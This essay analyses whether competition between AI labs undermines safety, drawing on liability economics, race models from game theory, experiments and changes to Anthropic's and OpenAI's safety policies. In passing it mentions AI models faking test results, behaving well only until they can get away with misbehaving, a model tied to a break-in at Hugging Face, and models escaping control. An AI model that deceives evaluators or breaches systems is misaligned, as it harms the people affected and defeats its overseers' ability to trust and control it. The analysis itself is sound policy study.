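Sacks and Doctorow also disagree about whether the labs need the government's help. Sacks says the easiest way to avoid superintelligence is for the two leading companies to agree not to build it, but Doctorow says a pact to stop competing would be flagrantly illegal. If Doctorow is right about the law, each company can only slow down alone and hope the other follows.

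How much safety rules protect incumbents depends on how legislators write them. The California bill that Newsom vetoed covered only the largest models, so most start-ups would have escaped its costs. But a start-up catching up with the frontier would have faced those costs just as it became a serious competitor. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) propose a new federal agency that would require safety testing and encourage competition.

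Townhall's main example of a captured regulator is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never approved a new trunk carrier (a major American airline). But the board did harm through its power to decide who could fly which routes and at what price. An agency that only checked whether aircraft were fit to fly would have had much less to offer the established airlines.

### When the seller pays for the harm

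Market pressure makes a product safer if the harm falls on the seller, or if buyers can see it in time to go elsewhere. Ordinary faults usually meet this condition. Suppose a company sells an AI bookkeeper to 1,000 businesses for $20,000 a year each. A fault makes it pay some invoices twice, which costs the average customer $30,000 a year. Fixing it would cost the company $5 million. Customers will find the missing money when they check their accounts, then demand refunds or move to a competitor. With $20 million of yearly revenue at stake, the company will fix the fault without a regulator telling it to.

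Now suppose another $5 million would remove a 1-in-1,000 chance that the same system sets off a financial collapse. The collapse would bankrupt the company, its competitors and its customers, and cost the world $1 trillion. The safeguard is therefore worth $1 billion to the world on average. But if the company is worth $100 million, its owners can lose no more than that in any lawsuit, so the safeguard is worth only $100,000 to them.

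Customers won't pay for the safeguard either. Each would have to spend an extra $5,000, but a customer with $1 million to lose would get only $1,000 worth of protection, and would get the same protection free if other customers paid. A more careful competitor could not win the company's customers after the collapse, because the collapse would have ruined it too.

Insurers also avoid losses on this scale. In the 1950s American insurers offered $60 million of liability cover for each nuclear power station, far less than a bad accident could cost. Electricity companies would not build on those terms, so in 1957 Congress capped their liability and promised public money to cover damage beyond the insured amount. The insurers' limit was a correct market signal that the risk was very large, and Congress chose to override it.

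Proponents of the market account can reply that small failures usually come before large ones. A company that stops its models from faking test results, for purely commercial reasons, may also prevent a much worse failure. This is a good argument about faults that show up early. It doesn't apply to a system that behaves well only until it can get away with behaving badly, because its customers would be satisfied with it until then.

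### Airlines after 1978

Airlines meet the condition unusually well. A crash kills the airline's own passengers and crew, destroys an expensive aircraft and makes headlines. In 1978 Congress began to end the Civil Aeronautics Board's control over fares and routes. According to The American Conservative, the established airlines had predicted disaster, arguing that new competitors would sacrifice safety to offer lower fares.

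After 1978, flying became much cheaper and fatal crashes became rarer. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no accident on a large American passenger airline killed more than one person, although in most of those years more than twice as many people flew as in 1978.

But Congress deregulated only the business side of flying. The Federal Aviation Administration could still certify aircraft, license pilots and ground airlines, so the record is not evidence that competition can replace strict safety rules. Accident rates had also been falling for decades before 1978, as jets and navigation improved, so deregulation may have had little effect on safety either way.

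Comparing airlines is more informative than looking at the overall trend. The economist Nancy Rose studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable airlines, particularly the smaller ones, tended to have more accidents. So financial pressure may reduce safety somewhat even in an industry where accidents are terrible for business.

A bad reputation doesn't always last, either. ValuJet, a low-cost airline, began flying in 1993. Three years later, one of its planes crashed, killing all 110 people on board. The regulator grounded the airline for months, and passengers stayed away. In 1997 ValuJet merged with a smaller airline and took that company's name, AirTran.

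### Emissions tests

Exhaust fumes mostly harm people other than the driver, so drivers generally just want their cars to pass emissions tests. Some American states run their own testing stations, but most leave testing to private garages. Bennett and colleagues (2013) asked in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* whether competition between garages made the tests better or worse.

Bennett and colleagues examined 28 million vehicle tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors passed more cars, and they were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. The researchers argue that the temptation to be lenient is strongest where price competition is restricted, since a garage that cannot offer a lower price can still offer an easier test. These are correlations, and garages with many competitors might differ from isolated ones in other ways. Still, the risk of losing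 customers gives a garage an obvious reason to be lenient.

There is similar evidence about carmakers. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that measured competition by each manufacturer's market share and by how many similar cars a buyer could choose instead. Cheating on emissions was more common where competition was stronger. Volkswagen had fitted its cars with devices that detected emissions tests and changed how the cars ran during them. The fraud eventually cost the company more than $30 billion, but only after outside researchers had measured its cars' emissions on the road and regulators had taken up the case. By then the cars had been polluting for years, so liability came too late to prevent the harm.

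The study of garages applies fairly directly to the outside evaluators whom Amodei wants inside the labs, because a lab that picks and pays its own evaluator is in much the same position as a driver choosing a garage. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, which gives Accenture a strong reason not to upset its client. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, says it takes no money from AI companies, although Sacks and others think it is too close to Anthropic's investors and staff.

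ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a discussion of the pacing debate, describes METR's position as a "monopoly on trust". That may be less of a problem than it seems. Bennett and colleagues cite economic theory in which a monopoly can be less corrupt than two competing firms, because customers who want a lenient answer have nowhere else to go. By that reasoning, a single evaluator would be stricter than several competing for the labs' business, as long as the labs cannot influence or replace it.

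### Which buyers demand safety

In May 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, applied similar reasoning to AI in *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, by Geoffrey Gertz and Emily Kilcrease. The paper argues that demand for safety depends on who is buying. It draws on dozens of confidential interviews and published research, but it describes possible markets and does not measure how buyers behave.

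Gertz and Kilcrease expect businesses and governments to be the more cautious customers. A bank that lets an AI agent move money will suffer if the agent makes a mistake, and it can afford to test the agent first. But a customer that is careful to avoid errors may not be careful about what it uses AI for. The Pentagon presumably wanted Claude to work reliably, but it refused the limits on weapons and surveillance that Anthropic asked for.

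Consumers are less likely to demand safety, because they know much less than the seller and many of the risks fall on other people. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals cannot tell whether it would help a stranger make a virus, and has little reason to pay more for one that wouldn't.

The number of sellers matters too, and CNAS finds drawbacks at both extremes. A single dominant AI company might become too big to fail and therefore hard for a government to discipline. Having many companies would make it harder to control who gets powerful AI and to coordinate on safety. CNAS wants the government to clarify when competitors may share safety information without breaking antitrust law. That clarification might settle part of the disagreement between Sacks and Doctorow.

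CNAS would also use the market to improve safety. It recommends that legislators settle in advance who is liable for misuse and misalignment, that governments support AI insurance, and that public agencies favor safe systems when they buy AI. It wants companies to disclose more, since investors and customers can't respond to risks they don't know about.

Market pressure is weakest when a company uses its AI internally, because no customer can object. The model behind the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased, and OpenAI was testing it on its own benchmark. No customer could have rejected the model before the break-in, though Sacks may be right that the embarrassment made reliability good for business afterwards. CNAS recommends that the law require companies to inform the government about severe risks of this kind.

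## What game theory and experiments say about racing

David Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for permission. How much a lab would lose by slowing down depends on how its rival would respond. Game theory studies situations like this, in which each player's best choice depends on what the others choose. Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own choice. An equilibrium can still be bad for every player, as it was for Scott Alexander's rats.

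### More teams, more risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of ability between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses how careful to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Care slows a team down, so its score is its ability minus its care, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a care level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working safely and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

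The number of teams is n. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. A team gets 1 point if its own AI works, 1 − e points if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum ability, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping all precautions adds only 1 to a team's score, which rarely changes the winner if abilities range from 0 to 10 but often does if they range from 0 to 1.

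Suppose no team knows any team's ability, including its own. The teams have no reason to behave differently from one another, so they all choose the same level of care, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team reduces its care by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, because the winner's AI works with probability s and the team then gets e points more than if a rival had won. The expected gain is therefore ε × se/μ. The reduction also adds a chance ε of disaster whenever the team would have won anyway, for an expected loss of ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the loss must be equal, or the team would change its level of care, so s = μ/(en).

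The chance of disaster is 1 − s, which equals 1 − μ/(en) when μ is less than en. Once μ reaches en, teams gain nothing by cutting corners and the risk is zero. With μ = 1 and e = 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If the teams minded losing half as much (e = 0.5), the risk would fall to zero for two teams and 60% for five.

This partly supports the rivalry account, because the teams could be companies, armies or university laboratories, and the formula doesn't include profit. But capitalism may well affect the number of teams and how much each one minds losing, both of which the model takes as given. Armstrong and colleagues think that μ, by contrast, depends largely on the technology.

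### Whether rivals should know about each other

To their surprise, Armstrong and colleagues found that information can make the race more dangerous. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give these results:

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% |
| Only its own ability | 33% |
| Every team's ability | 42% |

A team that knows only its own ability takes risks if it is weak. But a weak team wins only when all its rivals are weak too, which limits the danger. If every team's ability is public, even a very able leader takes risks when the runner-up is close behind.

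Extra teams can also make the race safer when each team knows only its own ability. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. Five teams are more likely to include a strong one, which can win without skimping on safety.

The case for labs keeping their progress secret is weaker when a small lead doesn't guarantee victory. The first result, which seems to support secrecy, comes from a model in which the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Real research involves more luck, and a lab with slightly fewer chips may still win with a better idea. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), models races in which a small lead only improves a team's chances. Publishing every team's ability then has two opposite effects. Rivals who discover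 that they are close cut more corners, while rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less. Public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races, where a small lead nearly guarantees victory, and it made everyone safer in less decisive ones.

The GovAI study also allowed the loser's system to cause a disaster. The more the loser's precautions matter, the more dangerous the race becomes, partly because each team can neglect safety and rely on the other's efforts. The assumption that the loser can cause a disaster seems realistic for AI, since the second-best lab's model could also escape or help someone make a weapon.

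### A prize with negative value

By 2026 economists knew well the idea that competition leads developers to underinvest in safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) calls this idea familiar and focuses on how large the effect is. Economists have used other recent models to study when competition has this effect and how bad it can get.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Safety work makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. If more firms share the same total resources, they spend a larger part on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

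They also find that a firm that achieves AGI can expect to gain only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained why in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so once the others are racing, it may as well join and hope to win.

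For example, suppose safe AGI would earn the winner an extra $100 billion, while a catastrophe would wipe out every firm, each worth $150 billion. If the chance of catastrophe is 50%, even the winner can expect to lose $25 billion, so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if the others build it anyway, a firm that stays out can expect to lose $75 billion. If it joins and has a one-in-five chance of winning, it can expect to lose only $65 billion. It will therefore join unless its entry would raise the chance of catastrophe by about six percentage points or more.

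This could explain why some executives warn of catastrophe and keep building, even if they mean what they say. It also suggests another reason for their calls for regulation. Sacks suspected that the labs wanted rules to hold back competitors, but Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News that firms may support industry-wide rules because common limits relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. A lab could have both motives, and we can't tell from the model which matters more to a particular lab.

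Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. When there are few firms, extra computing power can also make AGI safer, because they use some of it for safety work, but when there are many, it makes AGI more dangerous. A firm or a public project that puts safety first can also slow rivals down by convincingly committing to caution. UChicago News mentions Switzerland as a country trying something similar, but its public model, Apertus, is probably too far behind the frontier for OpenAI or Anthropic to adjust their plans to it.

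### Releasing too early or waiting too long

Competition doesn't always make firms hurry. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, consider two firms that can each release an AI product now or test it first. Releasing a product reveals whether it is safe, and a firm can withdraw it if it isn't. Tests catch only some unsafe products. A firm that releases a safe product first keeps more than half of the market afterwards.

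Suppose that the market for a safe product is worth $100 million in each of two periods. There is a 20% chance that the product is unsafe, which would cost $450 million in liability. The firms use the same methods, so either both products are safe or neither is. Tests are perfect but take up the first period, and a firm that releases first keeps 75% of the market. Each firm can then expect the following profit:

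| The firm's choice | If its rival tests first | If its rival releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| Test first | $40 million | $20 million |
| Release at once | $50 million | $35 million |

Each firm earns more by releasing immediately, whatever its rival does, so both do. Each then earns $35 million, although each would have earned $40 million if both had tested first.

Suppose instead that tests are useless, the chance of an unsafe product is 30%, and the first firm keeps only 55% of the market. A firm that goes first can expect to lose $26.5 million, while a rival that waits to see what happens can expect to earn $31.5 million. Neither will go first, even though they could expect to gain $5 million between them if one did.

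Choi and colleagues find that as products become more likely to be unsafe, competition first leads firms to release them too early and then to release too few. When the risk is high enough, competition makes no difference, because the firms would hold back even if they cooperated. Premature release is more likely when being first brings a large advantage and when the firms' technologies are similar. Sometimes each firm releases early only because it expects the other to, which Choi and colleagues attribute to fear of missing out.

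"Too little" here means less than would maximize the firms' combined profits. If an unsafe product would do enormous damage to everyone else, the public may be better off when both firms wait. The model fits a faulty chatbot better than a system that escapes human control, because it assumes a firm can withdraw its product before the product does more harm.

Choi and colleagues also qualify the market account's case for liability. A single firm that had to pay for all the damage would be too cautious, because its customers would receive part of the benefit from a safe product. If the customers' benefit were three times the firm's profit, the firm should pay for a quarter of the damage. But with two firms, even a well-chosen liability rule may not prevent premature release.

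### When rivals would slow down

Real labs can watch each other and change speed as they go. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-maximising firms that can do this would slow down without government intervention.

In the model, each firm can develop its AI at any speed from zero to a maximum. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle. It rises at a steady rate, g, a fraction of the firms' maximum speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster could happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means advancing only as fast as the threshold.

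Developing at full speed makes a firm's profits grow at a rate α, but a rival developing at full speed reduces that growth by β, which is smaller than α. Suppose both firms start at the threshold. Their profits grow at α − β if both race, but at only g(α − β) if both pace, so each firm's growth is higher by (1 − g)(α − β) when both race.

Racing also exposes the firms to a hazard, λ, the rate at which disasters occur. In the simplest case, this rate is the same at any distance above the threshold. An income that starts at $1 a year, grows at rate x and faces a discount rate r is worth 1/(r − x) today. A constant hazard lowers that value as much as reducing the growth rate by λ would. If both firms race, each firm's income is therefore worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ). If both pace, it is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)). Pacing together pays both firms more when λ is greater than (1 − g)(α − β).

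For example, let α be 40% a year, β 20% and g one half. Profits then grow by 20% a year if both firms race and by 10% if both pace. Racing adds 10 percentage points of growth, so the break-even hazard is 10% a year.

That figure comes from comparing two futures in which the firms act alike, so it doesn't show what each would choose on its own. Fudenberg and Koh show that below the break-even hazard, permanent pacing cannot be an equilibrium, because either firm would do better by racing. Above it, pacing can be an equilibrium, but so can racing until the hazard reaches a higher cutoff, (1 − g)α, which is 20% a year in this example. The higher cutoff applies to a leading firm whose rival always races. The rival's progress reduces the leader's growth by β whether or not the leader slows down, so by slowing down the leader gives up growth of (1 − g)α rather than (1 − g)(α − β).

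With a discount rate of 25% and current profits of $1 billion a year, each firm would be worth the following:

| Hazard while racing | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Possible equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | $10 billion | $6.7 billion | Racing |
| 15% a year | $5 billion | $6.7 billion | Racing or pacing |
| 25% a year | $3.3 billion | $6.7 billion | Pacing |

At 15% a year, the firms are in the kind of trap the rivalry account describes. Both would be better off pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. In a similar example from Fudenberg and Koh, a leader that slows down against a rival that never does earns about 1.5% less than it would by racing. The loss is small, but a firm that cares only about profit would still avoid it.

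At a 5% annual risk, ten years of racing would carry a 39% chance of disaster. Both firms would still prefer racing to pacing, even if they could sign a binding agreement to pace, so rivalry is not the problem. They accept the risk because they count only their own lost profits and not the harm to everyone else, as we would expect from the economic-system account. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took some of the wider losses into account.

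Faster safety research also helps. If the threshold rose at 80% of the firms' maximum speed, the two cutoffs would fall from 10% and 20% to 4% and 8%. The firms would give up less growth by pacing, so a smaller danger would persuade them to do it.

Pacing is harder to start when capabilities are already well beyond the threshold, because the danger continues while the firms wait for safety to catch up. With a 15% hazard in the same example, the firms would accept a pause of up to about 15 months, but would rather race if safety work would take longer. This is worrying if Pachocki and Hubinger are right about how much alignment work remains.

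Labs use new models internally before releasing them, so a firm could race in secret and build up a lead before its rival noticed. At intermediate hazards, pacing then lasts only if the delay before discovery is short enough. In this example, Fudenberg and Koh's formula allows a delay of up to about four years at a 15% hazard, but only about eight months at 11%. They suggest that placing outside evaluators, such as METR, in the labs could shorten the delay.

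Armstrong and colleagues were more pessimistic about openness, partly because the teams in their model choose a level of care once and cannot react to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that sees its rival speeding up can respond, so information also deters cheating. Openness therefore looks most useful when labs have agreed to slow down, or would like to, and need to know whether the others are slowing down.

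### An experiment with people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each playing a technology company. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

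A winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of this depended on how often they had played Unsafe. For someone who had always played Unsafe, it was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The game gave players a strong reason to choose Unsafe. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 units each in the 10% group, but only 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. Even in the 90% group, a player whose rival always chose Safe could raise their expected earnings from 59 to 99 units by choosing Unsafe once, because a lead of half a step was enough to win.

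Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses in advance, and both failed. They expected people in the 90% group to play Safe more often than people in the 60% group, but both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. They also expected people's taste for risk, which they measured with a separate gamble, to predict Unsafe choices, and it didn't.

The researchers added the 10% group later, and its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference between groups looked real in a simple comparison, but it was not statistically significant in regressions that adjusted for age, sex, nationality and taste for risk. Nationality could matter because 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

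After these failures, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. Their main regressions covered 2,888 choices by 338 participants. The clearest pattern was that people tended to answer Unsafe with Unsafe. In one regression, the odds of a participant choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if their rival had chosen it in the previous round. The link was weaker, and just missed statistical significance, in the type of regression they had preregistered, which allowed for some pairs taking more risks than others throughout.

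The evidence that players who fall behind choose Unsafe more often is weaker than the paper's title suggests. This tendency was statistically significant in only one of the four main regressions that included players' positions in the race, and then only after a round in which both players had chosen Safe. In the two simplest of the four, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. These findings are exploratory, and a new experiment would have to confirm them.

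Every group faced the same competition, so the study cannot show what removing it would do. Fernández Domingos and Han would have needed some people to play alone, or to receive the same prize wherever they finished. Hill and Stein's study of biologists is better evidence on the effect of competition because it includes teams that had less reason to race. Another limit of the experiment is that a setback hurt only the person who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster would also hurt outsiders.

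### The same game with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. People also differed from one another much more than repeated runs of most of the models did.

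It is unclear how well the models followed the game. Pham and colleagues checked this most thoroughly with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time. In some versions its choices also depended on which letter stood for Safe, although the game was the same.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players. Adding players did not steadily increase Unsafe choices, although Armstrong and colleagues' simplest formula might lead one to expect that it would. This is weak evidence against the formula, since the models may not have understood their situation and the experiment was exploratory. We can also infer very little from it about how companies would behave, even companies that use these models.

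### What the models assume

All these models assume that developers can make AI safer by slowing down. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that takes every precaution runs no risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race between two states, assumes that the chance of building an aligned AGI approaches certainty as they spend longer on safety research. Proponents of the technology account would dispute this assumption, and if they are right, a slower race might only postpone the disaster.

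Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety improves at the same rate whether or not the firms slow down. But a pause could speed up safety work by freeing researchers and computing power for it, or slow it down if researchers need more capable AI models to study or to help them. Pachocki expects to need such help, so a lab that shares his view has a reason to keep going that these game-theory models leave out.

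The temptation to race also depends on the prize, and is strongest when first place is worth far more than second. If Doctorow is right that customers can switch easily and that Chinese models are close behind, a small lead may not be worth much commercially. It would be worth far more if the leading lab could use its AI to build better AI and widen its lead. Anthropic seems to expect something like this, and a lab with that expectation will race harder even if it turns out to be wrong.

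The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also know the hazard and agree about it. Real developers disagree widely about the danger, and a firm that believes it is negligible will race however large it is. Even alarming estimates may be too low to make pacing profitable. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade comes to a little over 1% a year if the risk is spread evenly, far below the 10% break-even point in the example above. On these assumptions, a company that accepted an estimate of 1% a year and cared only about profit would keep racing, although the break-even point for a real lab could be quite different.

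Finally, the theory assumes that players work out their best response to each other, and the people in the experiment apparently did not. Fernández Domingos and Han built a model of the game in which strategies that earn more become more common. According to Pham and colleagues, the model's standard settings predict that players facing a maximum risk of 90% will choose Unsafe only 1.9% of the time, but participants chose it 56% of the time. Executives running AI labs have more time and better advice than someone playing online for a few pounds, but unlike the participants, they don't know the exact rules, prizes and risks.

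## What AI companies have done under competitive pressure

AI companies publish safety policies and explain their revisions, so outsiders can partly see how they behave under competitive pressure. Anthropic has the longest record because it was the first company to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

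The policy consisted mainly of conditional promises. If a model reached a certain level of capability, such as the ability to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards ready or pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless the company's safeguards kept the risks acceptable.

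*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for GovAI's blog, points to a footnote in the first version of the policy that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. In the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception considerably. It said it might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, though it would also press the American government to act. Many people still took the policy's commitments as binding, and Williams and Freund write that Anthropic failed to correct them.

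Until 2026 the promise was fairly easy to keep. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, including programs that block dangerous requests and answers, and later judged the burden reasonable. The same month, it narrowed the matching security standard, which protects a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from theft. The standard already didn't require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and Anthropic extended that exemption to all sophisticated insiders. It explained that the danger came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a few employees stealing the weights would add little to it. That may well be right, but a company that writes its own standard can also change it just before having to meet it.

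### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. It separated measures Anthropic would take whatever others did from a more demanding list that the company recommended to the whole industry but would not commit to following alone. Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, but protection against theft by state-backed hackers, previously a requirement for future models, became a recommendation.

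Anthropic (2026) attributed the change to ambiguous tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements that one company could hardly meet alone.

The tests were ambiguous mostly for technical reasons. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing them didn't prove that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial also gave unclear results. A public laboratory would have had the same problem. Anthropic added, however, that these studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Companies choose how quickly to release new models, and competition probably makes them move faster.

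Anthropic said governments had come to put competitiveness and economic growth first. This political climate is an institutional problem, and either structural account can explain it, since a government might neglect safety because companies lobbied it or because it feared falling behind China.

The requirements that a company could not meet alone are harder to classify. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. A lab with no commercial rivals could not achieve it either. But such strong security is needed only because of rivalry between countries, since hostile states might want to steal the model. Merging all the American labs into one would do little to solve this problem.

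Competition between companies is therefore only part of the explanation in the announcement, but it is much more prominent in the policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but says it looks likely enough to prepare for.

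Anthropic gave up its promise because of a forecast, not because a rival had overtaken it during a pause. This fits Dafoe's view that competition mostly works through people who expect to lose and adapt in advance. The decision is decent evidence that fear of rivals affects safety policies, but not that a pause would have put Anthropic at a disadvantage. A company that no longer wanted to keep its promise could also have given the same reason.

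Williams and Freund report another justification for changing Anthropic's policy, one that doesn't depend on rivals. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had passed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. A monopolist would have the same incentive, because pausing would cost it money too.

They disliked the change at first but later accepted it. As they see it, Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, kept the promise and used the exception, or dropped the promise openly, which they thought best. Using the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own models added little to the danger, and they had never considered a pause likely. I find their argument about honesty persuasive, but it concedes the critics' main point that a voluntary promise to stop did not last until stopping became expensive.

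### Promises that depend on competitors

In an appendix to the new policy, Anthropic described what it would do in three situations that depend on its competitors. The last row of this table shows a case that the appendix does not cover.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model and clearly leads | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
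| Every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor is about level and careless | None |

The missing case is probably the most likely one. The conditions are also hard to meet, because Anthropic would need clear or strong evidence about what happens inside other labs. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a personal blog, makes a similar complaint about an Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did the same. The blogger argues that Anthropic would never have to keep the pledge, because one of the rivals will never slow down.

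Conditional promises still have some value. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can sustain a slower pace because each would speed up if the other did. But each firm has to believe that the other will keep to the slower pace, and a promise with an appendix full of exceptions may not convince it.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April it clarified that it might also pause in other situations, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) states that the company "would strongly consider" doing so. Anthropic also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. In July, however, it went from sharing completely unredacted reports with all staff who had regular clearance to promising them to at least 200 employees.

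The April and July revisions also changed the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic now considers it met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also met if automation has probably doubled the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings what would previously have taken two. For example, if more computing power and better algorithms together normally multiply a model's effective scale by 9 in a year, doubling the pace would multiply it by 81. Anthropic specified in July that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI's help.

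On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had crossed the threshold, which weakens the suspicion that it was moving the threshold as it got closer. In the filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The evaluator METR had calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from Anthropic's private August figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The complaint about ambiguous tests seems to have been sincere, since even people with access to the private data could not settle the question.

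Crossing the threshold committed Anthropic to work on several goals, such as recording all critical AI development and using AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by staff or models, but not to pause. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic has met at least one early. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October the company finished a system for finding ways around its own safeguards, nearly three months ahead of schedule. The old policy was stricter about automated research. Once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

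### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI wrote an exception for competition into its policy. It said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective, which presumably means more protective than the other developer's.

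Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause. The conditions do prevent the worst outcome, because OpenAI could lower its safeguards only part of the way to a careless rival's level. The condition about overall risk is the weakest, because it is easiest to satisfy when the situation is already bad. If a rival has already released a system that helps people make weapons, a second such system may add little to the danger.

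It is unclear whether the clause still applies. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI's other changes around then were stricter. Its new monitoring added about 20% to its use of computing power, which is a lot for a company that competes with others for chips. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). It admitted that such documents could not yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

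There is also some evidence of haste. In April 2025, The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety testing since GPT-4. We would expect this if companies were racing each other, but shorter testing isn't always worse. OpenAI said at the time that it was improving models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and was building automated tests to keep up. A small update may need less testing, and many automated tests run faster than people could do them. Competition may still explain why OpenAI was updating its models so often.

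### Amodei's pacing proposal

By the summer of 2026, some people wanted the whole industry to slow down, and a petition called "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July. Jacob Coxon, an employee leaving Anthropic, blamed the race with OpenAI. He is only one person, but his account deserves some weight because he had less reason than an executive to make excuses for the company.

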